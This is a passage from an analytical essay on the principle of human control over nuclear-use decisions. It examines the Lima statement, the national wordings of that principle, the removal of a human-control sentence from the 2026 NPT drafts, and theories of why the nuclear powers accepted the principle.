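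In the Lima statement, "the decision to use nuclear weapons" can mean only the choice to use one at all, or it can also include the choice of target. Consider a case where a President orders a strike on a mobile missile launcher, the launcher moves, and software sends the missile new coordinates after the crew has completed its last task. Under the first reading, the President made the decision, but under the second, the software made part of it.

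The British and Chinese wordings are stricter in this case, because the weapon would go to a target that no authorised person had chosen. Under section 1638, it matters when the software changed the target. If it did so just before the crew turned their keys, turning them would still be a positive human action, though the crew might not know what they were firing at. Russia's list of controls could permit the change if commanders had already fixed the type of target and the area.

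One example of a **system armed in advance** is the fully automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet leaders are said to have rejected. The Lima statement does not specify when the human has to decide, so it does not rule out the argument that the leader who switched on such a system took the decision and the machine only carried it out. That argument is strained, because the machine determined that an attack had happened, when the leader had only decided what to do about a hypothetical one.

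Section 1638 and the three-power paper leave less room for a system that launches by itself once armed, since nobody would take any action to carry out the decision. The version of Perimeter with duty officers in a bunker would come much closer to meeting their requirements. So would Britain's letters to its submarine captains, who must read the instructions and act on them. But under that arrangement, British "political control" can already take the form of an instruction from a prime minister who may be dead. Russia promises human involvement "on an ongoing basis", which suggests that a single act of arming would not be enough, but its general papers on AI weapons accept so many forms of control that the question remains open.

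A leader who has four minutes and is offered one course of action still makes the decision, which satisfies all the texts about who decides. Warning times are short enough to make this case plausible. A separate clause in the three-power paper fits it better. In that clause, the governments undertake to keep instituting procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". Four minutes and one course of action fall short of that. However, the clause describes a continuing effort, and a missile's flight time can defeat that effort even when AI is not involved.

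Pakistan's wording is the only one in the first table with an adjective, "meaningful", that might change the result. A critic could say that the leader's control was not meaningful and the leader's government would answer that it was, which is the argument Russia wants to avoid.

### Approval without control

The last case shows why many specialists doubt that a human's approval is enough. In the debate on autonomous weapons, states have worked out what an operator needs to be in control. The list, which Su and colleagues summarise from a 2024 UN report, includes enough information about the weapon and the situation, room to exercise judgement, and the power to limit, change or interrupt the mission. The leader with one recommendation has little beyond the formal power to refuse it. If software has selected the evidence and ranked the options, the leader may have no way to test the conclusion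 they are approving. Two analysts quoted by Su and colleagues say that promises of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and rules accompany them.

This argument could apply to every President since the 1950s. None of them could check a radar return personally, and all would have relied on a briefing that officers prepared under pressure. If relying on others removed control, Presidents never had much of it. AI makes a difference only if leaders or their staff are less able to question it than to question people. An officer can explain why a warning looks doubtful or admit to being unsure, but many AI models can't give a reliable account of how they reached a result. If a state used similar software for warning and planning, both systems might also make the same mistake, and the state might take their agreement as confirmation.

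A leader's power to refuse is useful even when the leader knows little. The great fear is a strike on a false warning, and requiring a person's approval means that the default is not to launch. In 1983 Petrov could not prove that the satellites were wrong, but doubting them was enough. Control is weaker when the system proceeds unless somebody stops it, an arrangement known as having a human "on the loop". Su and colleagues point out that governments may differ on what human control means, and some might count this arrangement. If so, two states could affirm the same sentence while one of them built a system that launches by default. The word "control" alone does not rule this out, though no evidence suggests that any state has done it.

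Defenders of the Lima statement can reply that agreement required vague wording. China had declined to endorse the Seoul document, which contained the demanding three-power formula, but it accepted a sentence about the decision alone. Russia would not sign anything with "meaningful" in it, but it made a promise in its own words. A precise text would also have required governments to discuss how their command systems work, which they keep secret. On this view, it was better for China and the United States to agree on one step than for only Western governments and their partners to agree on the whole chain.

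The sequence of events fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because there is no public record of the United States offering China the longer formula by itself and China rejecting it. The Western governments gave up nothing in the compromise, because their three-power commitment stayed in place.

The reply also depends on whether further steps follow the vague first one. But the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, written after a Chinese missile test in July 2026, found it unclear whether either country had taken any steps in line with the statement. The Arms Control Association reported the same month that the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice.

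## What nuclear and UN forums have done with the principle

The five recognised nuclear powers could have taken the principle further at the NPT's review conferences, in the P5 process or in the UN General Assembly, and some of them also attend international summits on military AI. None of these forums has produced a text on human control that all five accept. The NPT parties came closest in May 2026, when a draft final document called for human control over decisions to employ nuclear weapons. The conference president removed that sentence the day before the conference ended.

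### The NPT before the 2026 conference

The three-power paper brought the principle into NPT diplomacy in 2022. Any party can submit a working paper to a review conference, but it commits only the governments that submit it. China and Russia did not join this one, and two years later the United States was still urging them to make the same commitment.

The 2022 conference could not turn the paper into a common position because the parties failed to agree on a final document. Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Arms Control Today).

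Between review conferences, the parties hold preparatory meetings to work out recommendations for the next one. The meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025 produced no agreed recommendations. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026), a bulletin from a disarmament campaign group, describes how each ended. In 2023 Iran, with support from Russia and Syria, prevented the meeting from even listing the chair's summary among its documents. In 2024 the summary became a working paper, but Russia insisted on a footnote stating that it did not reflect a consensus. In 2025 the parties adopted neither recommendations for the review conference nor a plan to improve the review process. Governments could raise AI at these meetings, but they could not turn what they said into agreed language.

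One of the papers for the 2025 meeting, the Stockholm Initiative's *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025), deals with AI at some length. The Initiative is a group of fourteen states without nuclear weapons, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland. These governments warn that AI in nuclear decision-making could lead to misinterpretations because of design flaws, biased data, misuse or unexpected interactions between the software and a conflict. They ask all nuclear-weapon states to commit to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, or to reaffirm that commitment if they have already made it.

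Their other requests were more practical. They asked the nuclear powers to use the P5 process to reach a common understanding of how new technologies affect their command systems, to promise not to attack or interfere with each other's systems, and to report regularly on what they are doing about the risks. Any power that had not yet held an independent "fail-safe review" of the safety and reliability of its weapons and related systems should do so. These measures would have protected the principle as well as repeating it, because a leader's promise to stay in control means less if an adversary can feed false warnings into the system.

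The fourteen governments conceded, however, that managing new technologies is "not a direct implementation" of Article VI, the treaty's disarmament obligation, and could argue only that it plays a "supportive role". AI therefore had a weaker claim on the conference's time than warhead numbers or nuclear testing.

They had not settled on a wording either. In one paragraph they want human control over decisions that "could lead to" nuclear use, which would include some steps before the leader's choice. In another they say decisions about deployment must also stay with humans, and in a third the commitment covers only decisions to use the weapons. They welcome the three-power paper as a promise of human "involvement" and leave out "control". This is probably loose drafting.

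A second group, the twelve-member Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, did not mention AI in the 97 paragraphs of its *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026). The closest passage is the eighth of eleven suggestions for reducing nuclear risks, which is to minimise vulnerabilities from "potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities". Four of the group's members (Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands) also belong to the Stockholm Initiative, and another, Mexico, had sponsored a UN resolution on human control over nuclear command only months before the recommendations. The group based its recommendations largely on its older working papers, so the omission is unlikely to mean that any member opposed the principle, but it suggests that human control was not among these governments' top priorities for the conference.

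Campaigners wanted much more than either group. Reaching Critical Will called on nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of their command, control and communications systems, and on everyone else to support prohibition. The Stockholm governments had not asked for such a ban, and some of the nuclear powers were openly planning to use AI in those systems.

### The human-control paragraph in the 2026 drafts

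The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April under Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN. Viet circulated a first draft of the final document after only ten days, to leave more time for bargaining, and four more versions followed.

| Date | Draft | Human control and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Zero draft | Effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times |
| 13 May | First revision | "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons", with talks on measures against named AI risks |
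| 17 May | Second revision | The same commitment, now "full and effective", with no named risks and a new reference to benefits |
| 21 May | Third revision | Only "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| 22 May | Final draft | No language on human control |

Many states supported the zero draft's language on human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Several wanted that language to refer specifically to decisions on nuclear use, and several thought the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command systems.

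The first revision met the request about decisions. The wording of the first and second revisions comes from *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, a comparison that calls for some caution because it is anonymous and unofficial. But *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an analysis by an NPT specialist who followed the conference, quotes the same phrase from the second revision.

The sentence in the first revision combined the two main earlier commitments. It took "control and involvement" from the three-power paper but, like the Lima statement, applied them only to decisions, not to the actions that inform those decisions or carry them out. For the United States, Britain and France, the NPT text would have been narrower than what they had already promised. For China, it would have added little to the Lima statement except a larger audience. The draft also welcomed the statements that nuclear-weapon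 states had already made "to this effect".

The rest of the paragraph called for "transparent and evidence-based discussions" to build confidence, and for measures against the risks of AI. Its examples of those risks were interference with command and communications, and the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces, where the two share equipment and an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Either could distort a nuclear decision even if a human makes it. Four days later, the second revision strengthened the commitment on human control by adding the words "full and", but it deleted the examples. It also asked states to make the most of AI's benefits for disarmament and non-proliferation.

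A neighbouring paragraph in both revisions suggested ways to reduce the danger of nuclear war, including keeping weapons at the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and adopting procedures to give leaders more time to decide. These measures would have helped somewhat in the case of the leader who has four minutes to decide and only one recommendation.

The third revision, on 21 May, dropped the sentence on human control and much of this practical detail. Elbahtimy reports that it called on the nuclear powers only to "explore voluntary measures" and added that no measure suits everyone. The only remaining reference to AI was the phrase about emerging technologies, as one topic in a list. InDepthNews (2026) dates the removal to the final draft, but Elbahtimy described the third revision on the day it came out.

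### Who wanted the sentence removed

Proposals for human control over nuclear command had unusually broad support at first, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026) in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. Supporters included Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea, Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mainly developing countries. Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Russia objected that the reference to human control was unnecessary, and it was removed.

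Russia had affirmed the principle in its national report to the same conference and was not disputing it. It was willing to describe its own policy, but not to let the NPT parties describe a common policy for all five nuclear powers.

It is harder to establish what the other four did. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts. Sethi and Samudra, however, attribute the refusal to the nuclear-armed states as a group and infer that these states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use "open as a bargaining chip". Flatoff and Kimball also describe the five working together on the draft, but to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of nuclear weapons.

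The bargaining-chip theory fits Russia better than the Western powers. The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader version of the commitment in 2022 without asking for anything in return, so they had little left to trade. They may still have let the sentence be dropped without objecting. No public evidence shows that they or China opposed or defended it in the final days.

Part of the problem is that those days were secret, although delegates began going through the second revision paragraph by paragraph in open session. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), covers nearly three and a half hours on the afternoon of Monday 18 May. Delegates spent that time on the end of the preamble and the early operative paragraphs, mostly on nuclear inspections. When the session closed, they had only reached paragraphs 10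 to 14, and the sentence on human control was in paragraph 59. Viet complained that delegations were repeating old positions and would not finish at that pace.

On the Tuesday, some states asked for the meeting to be closed, and observers had to leave, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026). The next draft the public saw, two days later, no longer contained the sentence.

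Viet was also shortening the whole document, from 93 operative paragraphs in the second revision to 45 in the third. The cuts removed references to New START, the expired treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, and an expression of "grave concern" about nuclear plants in Ukraine. Some of the language on AI might have been cut only for brevity. But a president who wanted to keep the central commitment could have found room for its single sentence.

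Two other passages show that a contested or purely declaratory sentence could survive the negotiations. The United States tried to remove language supporting the treaty banning nuclear tests, but Flatoff and Kimball report that a large majority of states successfully defended it. Viet also moved the statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" from the preamble to the first operative paragraph. All five nuclear powers had already jointly endorsed that statement, but they had never done so for a sentence on human control, so Viet had no text agreed by all five to show Russia. The many supporters of the human control sentence also do not seem to have made it a condition of accepting the document, whereas the United States did so with its language on Iran.

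### AI and the failure of the conference

The conference ended on 22 May without a final document, the third in a row to do so. States failed to agree because of issues other than AI, mainly a paragraph stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

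Viet had released the last draft at midnight, at the start of the final day. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that only the paragraph on Iran was still in brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed on. Late that afternoon, Viet announced that there was no agreement and withdrew the draft, rather than put it to the conference and make somebody block it in public. The ambassador told reporters that "no one blocked consensus" because there had been no consensus to block.

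The sentence on human control could hardly have caused this, since it had been deleted the day before. Its removal may have slightly reduced enthusiasm for the remaining text. Elbahtimy describes widespread indifference among the treaty's traditional supporters, who attributed the late deletions to the nuclear powers. But those supporters had larger grievances, such as the absence of any commitment to resume arms control negotiations. The UN press service's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* mentions AI as a background danger, not as an obstacle to agreement.

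The failure did remove a chance to question the nuclear powers about the principle. The third revision would have set aside a session at future review conferences for each of the five nuclear powers to discuss its national report, and the UN's disarmament office would have collected questions from other governments in advance. Other states could have asked the Americans why their 2026 report left out the phrase "all actions critical to", or the Russians what makes human involvement "decisive".

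The final draft had already weakened this procedure by confining the sessions to the next review cycle, moving them into a "private plenary" and dropping the requirement for interactive discussion. The document was then not adopted, so the procedure did not take effect. The parties will hold their next preparatory meeting in 2028 and the next review conference in 2031.

### The P5 process

The P5 process is the only regular meeting at which all five recognised nuclear powers could discuss their command systems in private. Since 2010 it has brought together officials, sometimes at deputy-minister level and sometimes at technical-expert level. The five have never met in this format at head-of-state level, so the Lima statement was made at a higher level than any P5 process meeting.

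The five are known to have met twice in 2026. *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* (Liang and Flatoff, 2026) reports the first meeting, held in Casablanca shortly before the review conference, citing diplomatic sources who thought a joint statement at the conference unlikely. The second took place in New York in the week of 5 October, alongside the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The governments did not publicise it, and it became known because several diplomats spoke anonymously to Arms Control Today for *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). When that report appeared in November, none of the five had said what its officials discussed or whether they agreed on anything.

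The best clue to the agenda comes from France, which chairs the process. On 27 April its foreign minister told the review conference that the five would be urged this year to discuss measures to reduce strategic risks, a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons, the entry into force of the test ban treaty, and talks on strategic stability. AI is not on that list, and no public account of either meeting includes it as a topic. I infer only from the breadth of the topics that AI would fit easily under strategic risks, and that officials explaining their nuclear doctrines to each other might well discuss the roles of people and machines in a nuclear decision.

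The Stockholm Initiative had asked for this conversation in April 2025, and nothing public indicates that the five have held it. Their exchanges on nuclear testing are better documented. During the review conference, an American delegate said that the United States had proposed a P5 working group on the scope of national test moratoria, the Arms Control Association reported in May. In the week of the October meeting, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw repeated the accusation that China had conducted a secret nuclear test in 2020, speaking at a public event at the UN. Several diplomatic observers called the presentation "confrontational".

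China also distrusts the wider talks that the Western powers want. On 29 April its disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, told the review conference that an American proposal for multilateral talks on arms control and strategic stability was an attempt to shift responsibility onto others, and that China had "no interest" in it. Human control would be one of the easier subjects for such talks, because China has already accepted the basic idea. But the five may never discuss it if they can do so only as part of a package that China rejects.

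### The General Assembly and the military AI summits

The General Assembly does not need consensus, so a majority of states can adopt a resolution over the objections of every nuclear power, but the resolution is only a recommendation. The Assembly has taken up AI on two tracks. Resolution 79/239, of December 2024, concerned military AI in general and asked governments for their views. The Chinese and Russian submissions of 2025 were responses to it.

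Mexico then submitted a resolution specifically on nuclear command to the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it in December 2025 as resolution 80/23. According to Sethi and Samudra, it pressed the nuclear-armed states to maintain human control over nuclear command, control and communications. They call the language in the NPT drafts a "softer formulation" of the same demand, and find it striking that the nuclear-armed states would not accept even that a few months later.

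Mexico's resolution covers the whole command system, while the Lima statement covers only the decision, so a government could affirm the Lima principle and oppose the resolution without contradicting itself. The United States, Britain and France would find this position harder to defend, since their own paper also goes beyond the decision. They could object to how the resolution phrases its demand, or to the Assembly telling them how to run their forces, but they could not easily object to the substance.

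This argument does not support opposition to the NPT sentence, because by its first revision the sentence concerned decisions to employ nuclear weapons, the same step that Biden and Xi had named in Lima.

The demanding version of the principle has gone furthest outside the UN, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, produced the *Blueprint for Action*, which applies the three-power formula on informing and executing nuclear decisions to everyone who endorses it. The *Blueprint* adds that this is without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which made it easier for states that want the weapons abolished to accept wording on how to control them. About sixty governments endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China declined, and Russia was not among the endorsers.

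Most of the governments on that list have no nuclear weapons, so for them the sentence is a statement of what they expect of others. The list still matters, because a norm depends on such expectations and because Pakistan accepted a text that three NPT powers had written.

Support for the summits' documents has since fallen. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. China again did not endorse it, and neither did the United States, which had endorsed the 2024 document.

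## Why the nuclear powers accepted this principle

Biden and Xi affirmed human control at a time when their governments could agree on very little else about nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained why it accepted this principle, so an explanation has to draw on the terms of the agreement, the interests of the states and the history of other arms agreements. Several analysts think the principle was simply easy to accept. Set out in full, that explanation has six premises:

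1. The principle described what the nuclear powers already did, so it cost them nothing.
2. Leaders do not want to give up their own authority to launch.
3. The principle names one act that everyone can picture and fears.
4. It required no inspections and no disclosure of secrets.
5. It left governments free to use AI in early warning and decision support.
6. It gave rivals a cheap way to look responsible at a tense time.

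The first two premises are sound for states that are confident they could retaliate after a surprise attack, but less so for other states. The sixth premise explains the least about why the nuclear powers accepted the principle.

### It described existing practice

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to rule out launch decisions by AI because "it is something they would never have considered anyway". This is well documented for the United States. In October 2024, a month before the Lima meeting, Biden issued a memorandum barring the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. For China, Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the People's Liberation Army, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The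 army would be unlikely to publish requests for a secret launch system, but the study suggests that automating these decisions is not a priority.

China refused for months to make this promise, which is odd if making it meant giving up nothing. In the summer of 2024, Tarun Chhabra, a technology official at the US National Security Council, said that all countries should agree to keep autonomous systems away from launch decisions. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported that September that the White House had disclosed China's refusal.

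Accepting the principle probably posed a diplomatic problem for China rather than a military one. China had reportedly been resisting nuclear arms talks of any kind. It still rejects three-way arms control, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026). A promise about nuclear command made at Washington's request could have looked like the first concession in a negotiation that Beijing did not want. In Lima, the promise was instead part of a paragraph about AI. China's decade-long nuclear build-up can't explain why its position changed between September and November, though it may have made its leaders more relaxed about the subject.

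A promise to maintain current practice also rules out changing it, and some Americans wanted that option. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. They warned that hypersonic cruise missiles might arrive only six minutes after launch. Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each type of attack. The AI would then detect an attack, identify its type, choose among the approved responses and direct the strike. It would have made more judgments than Perimeter, which only had to establish that an attack had happened and that the leadership was out of reach.

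Lowther and McGiffin also considered three other solutions: forces that could better survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains; a policy of attacking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike; and American missiles placed close enough to an adversary to put it under the same time pressure. They saw serious drawbacks in all three, but conceded that AI was "no panacea".

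O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied a month later that the threat was not new, because submarines with cruise missiles had been able to threaten Washington since the Cold War. O'Brien added that a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long distance than an ordinary ballistic missile, which gives a president more time. Singer argues instead that glide vehicles manoeuvre around sensors and may cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. Both could be right about different parts of the flight, since satellites would probably detect the launch rocket, but ground radars might not detect the vehicle until late.

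O'Brien's stronger point is that there are safer ways to protect a president's ability to command. The United States could add mobile command posts, give its submarine captains letters like the British ones, or restore mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft. None of these could start a war through a programming error. An adversary would also feed false data to an automated system before a crisis and attack its sensors during one. The United States took O'Brien's position, first in the 2022 nuclear posture review and then in section 1638. For a country with submarines that would probably survive a first strike, the option given up in Lima had little value.

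### Leaders want to keep their authority

Singer argues that no politician would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order the use of nuclear weapons, so he would lose that sole authority if an AI could also launch them.

Yet leaders have given this authority away before. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) points out that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated it to military commanders for various circumstances. Perimeter would have passed it to a few officers in a bunker. In such arrangements, leaders typically keep their authority while they can exercise it. They give up only the power to prevent retaliation after they are dead or cut off, which is easier to part with.

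A state that fears a first strike on its leaders has a reason to automate. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expect the states that are least sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to accept the most risk from automation. A state with secure forces gains a little speed from automation and takes on the danger of an accident, while a state that might lose its command system in the first minutes of an attack could see automation as a way to keep its deterrent credible.

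A leader's wish to keep control can also be a reason to automate nuclear forces. A regime that fears a coup might prefer software to generals, because automation would let a small number of trusted people control those forces.

The public positions of the nuclear powers only partly fit this theory. North Korea fits best, because it has a small arsenal, good reason to fear an attack on its leader, and a law on automatic strikes. But Pakistan has endorsed one of the broadest versions of the principle despite its very short warning times. Russia still has its Perimeter system and supports human involvement only in its own wording, which a government might do if it liked the principle and wanted to keep its options open.

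### One act that everyone can picture

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote for the Arms Control Association that automating launch authority is among the gravest risks of AI but also "relatively easy to proscribe", because people understand it well. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly noted in November 2026 that public discussion usually starts from the image of an algorithm launching a nuclear weapon, and that governments have found this relatively easy to disavow. Singer traces the image to *The Invisible Boy*, a 1957 film.

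Films have made the idea of a machine that starts a nuclear war familiar, so diplomats can agree to prevent it without first defining it. Russia objects to most of the terms that other governments propose for military AI, but it has not asked for a definition of such a machine. Films have not made people as familiar with the idea of a warning system that learned from unrepresentative data.

An act everyone fears can still be useful to a government that wants to frighten others. Nuclear threats are often hard to believe because carrying them out would invite destruction in return. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such a confrontation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Schelling also imagined a "little black box" that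 would respond automatically to what an enemy did. An article in War on the Rocks explains that the more automatic the response, the less reason the enemy has to test whether the threat is serious.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea on British members of Parliament and the British public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that people would control the launch, and others that a computer would launch automatically if it detected an intervention. They report that members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat than the human-controlled one, and that members of Parliament were nine points more willing to back down when the threat was automated.

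These effects are modest and the results inconsistent, since the politicians did not find the automated threat any more believable on average. A survey about a fictional crisis is also a poor guide to what a cabinet would do in a real one. But the experiments do show that automation could have a benefit as well as a drawback, and the benefit would go mainly to a state that wanted to change borders by threatening its neighbours. Automated threats also worked against the state making them, because they made the British public more willing to spend on defence and less willing to disarm than vague threats did.

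The nuclear powers could renounce automated launch because they saw little use for it, as well as fearing it. Fear alone can't explain the decision, because everyone can picture a nuclear explosion and these states still have not agreed to ban the use of nuclear weapons.

### No inspections and no disclosure

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a theory of why states usually fail to limit their weapons even when a limit would save both sides money. A state needs enough monitoring to be confident that its rival is complying, but that monitoring may also reveal information that would help the state win a war. If enough monitoring to satisfy one state would endanger the other, they cannot make a deal.

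After the Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed the country's weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq obstructed the inspections even though it had suspended the programmes by 1996. Inspectors in a nuclear command system would cause a similar problem, since evidence that a person must approve a launch may also show an enemy how to prevent one.

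States can sometimes do without inspections. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit air forces, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal without inspections is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. It is the chance λ that a secret effort succeeds, times the gain G from succeeding rather than being caught and punished, minus the cost k of the effort. The left-hand side is what the cheater stands to lose. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides the costs of arming or conflict, and τ is the chance that the other side's own intelligence detects an unfinished effort. The factor δ discounts the future.

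For automated launch, τ must be very low, because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not whether its launch software waits for a person. The model also assumes that everyone learns of a successful effort immediately, but a government could hide a launch program even after finishing it. An agreement without inspections should therefore fail unless governments see so little to gain from automation that the temptation on the right-hand side is very small. Coe and Vaynman set aside the case in which a state doesn't want to arm as "uninteresting", because that state needs no deal to restrain it. The Lima statement is probably close to this case. It could do without inspections because neither country wanted to automate the decision, but it provides no way to detect whether either country changes its mind.

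The lack of inspections removed an obstacle, but it did not give anyone a reason to agree. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States refuses to make the same promise, which would require no inspections but would change American war plans. Russia opposed the 2026 NPT drafts' sentence on human control, which also required no inspections.

### Freedom to use AI everywhere else

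The Lima statement does not cover warning and advice, the areas where armed forces most want AI. Su and colleagues found that fear of being left behind may push states to automate more of their nuclear forces. In early warning, this includes the fear of missing a stealthy attack and the fear of a false alarm. These fears would have made a rule on warning systems harder to accept.

The best objection is that the United States, Britain and France had already accepted the broader rule in their 2022 paper, so they did not need the narrow wording. But even the United States did not include the broader rule everywhere it could. According to Shanahan, who does not give the reason, the State Department's first draft of a political declaration on military AI contained the rule, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons at all. The rule may also have constrained the three governments little,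 because it still allows software to inform a leader.

*Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019), a working paper revised in May 2026, helps explain why governments gave up one use of AI and kept the others. States seldom limit a weapon before at least one of them has it. Canfil attributes this to secrecy. A country that leads in a technology hides its work so that rivals can't copy it, but the rivals also hide theirs, so the leading country doesn't know how quickly they are catching up. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in service. An early limit appeals only to an unusually far-sighted leading country that expects to lose its advantage soon. Canfil supports the theory with case studies of weather weapons and systems for launching missiles from the deep sea, and with data on early agreements since 1850.

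AI for warning and war planning fits this theory well. The United States and China both hide what they have, and each may hope that it is ahead. Perry World House, citing Canfil's later article *The Opacity Trap* (2026), lists the wish to stay flexible early in a technology's adoption among the obstacles to agreement. Automated launch was different because there was no sign that either country was racing to build it. Neither needed to know the other's progress before giving it up. The Biden administration might fit the theory's description of a far-sighted leader, since it was trying to protect an American lead in AI, but the promise it sought from China would not have slowed Chinese AI in any field where that lead mattered.

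### A cheap sign of responsibility

Relations between the United States and China were so bad in November 2024 that any agreement looked like an achievement. The United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips, and Trump was about to return to office. Alex Wong, Trump's choice for deputy national security adviser, had told Americans to prepare for tension and possible conflict on a scale not seen since the Second World War, according to CEPA's *China, the US and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung*. The agreement let Biden and Xi show that they could still manage the most dangerous part of the relationship without making concessions on chips or warheads.

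Affirming human control tells a rival very little, because a government that secretly planned to automate its launch decisions could do so as readily as one that didn't. The statement is more likely to be meant for the public and third countries than for the rival's intelligence services.

The premise also fails to explain the timing. Relations were tense in May and September 2024 as well, and China could have earned the same credit then. Another opportunity came in November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommended that all three commit to "meaningful human control over nuclear-use decisions". Their declaration did not include this commitment, which would have been a very easy way to look responsible if that had been their main motive.

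### Is AI easier to discuss together with nuclear weapons?

On most of these premises, automated launch was an unusually easy case. Perry World House is more hopeful, suggesting that there may be more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than in either field alone. It has started a project to find measures that both the United States and China might accept. Nuclear diplomacy has stalled since New START expired without a successor, and the Cold War model of treaties between two superpowers does not suit three large nuclear powers. But concern about AI has created some momentum for cooperation, and the centre hopes that nuclear risk reduction can "piggyback" on it.

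The centre thinks the usual obstacles are real but overstated. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so even though AI changes quickly, an agreement made now would still apply to capabilities that will remain unsettled for years. Private companies complicate any deal, but their standards and testing practices are partly public, so governments can refer to them more easily than to classified programmes.

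There is some support for this in the record. China rejected nuclear arms talks but still accepted a sentence about nuclear decisions when it came in a paragraph on AI. The evidence since then is less encouraging. The NPT parties could not keep a similar sentence in their draft, and trade and finance officials are in charge of the AI dialogue of September 2026. The Lima statement also succeeded because it restricted nothing that either side wanted. A limit on AI in early warning would be harder to agree on, because nuclear command is secret and it is unclear who is ahead in AI. Perry World House has identified a promising area for agreements, but one easy agreement is weak evidence that harder ones will follow.

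### What a costless promise can still do

A government can suffer for breaking a promise that was easy to make. Schwartz and Horowitz want a multilateral ban on automated launch, even though they think verifying it may be impossible, because a formal public commitment would make violations more damaging to the violator. They would prefer a legally binding agreement that each party also writes into its own law. The Lima statement is much weaker than that. They cite experiments by other researchers which found that Americans punish leaders for backing down from explicit nuclear threats but not from vague ones. If promises work the same way, a government could escape most of the blame by arguing that its new system still left a human in control.

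The statement can also give talks a starting point, as Jake Sullivan hoped it would, and advocates have used it that way. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposal for Shenzhen combined the promise of human control with senior-level channels on AI and nuclear risk and regular reviews by each country of its own systems' safety. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged American and Chinese officials to go further in their September dialogue and discuss the risk of losing control of the most advanced AI models. Governments have been slower to build on the statement. They have since agreed to talk about AI, but there is no public evidence that the Lima statement led to those talks.

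The consequences of breaking the promise depend on why a government would want to automate. A government that wanted to coerce its neighbours with an automatic launch system would have to tell them about it, which would reveal that it had broken its promise. Other governments could then cite the promise to justify sanctions, which Schwartz and Horowitz suggest threatening in advance. But a government that only wanted to be sure of retaliating could build its system in secret, and would face no consequences for breaking the promise until somebody found out.

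## What the principle does not cover

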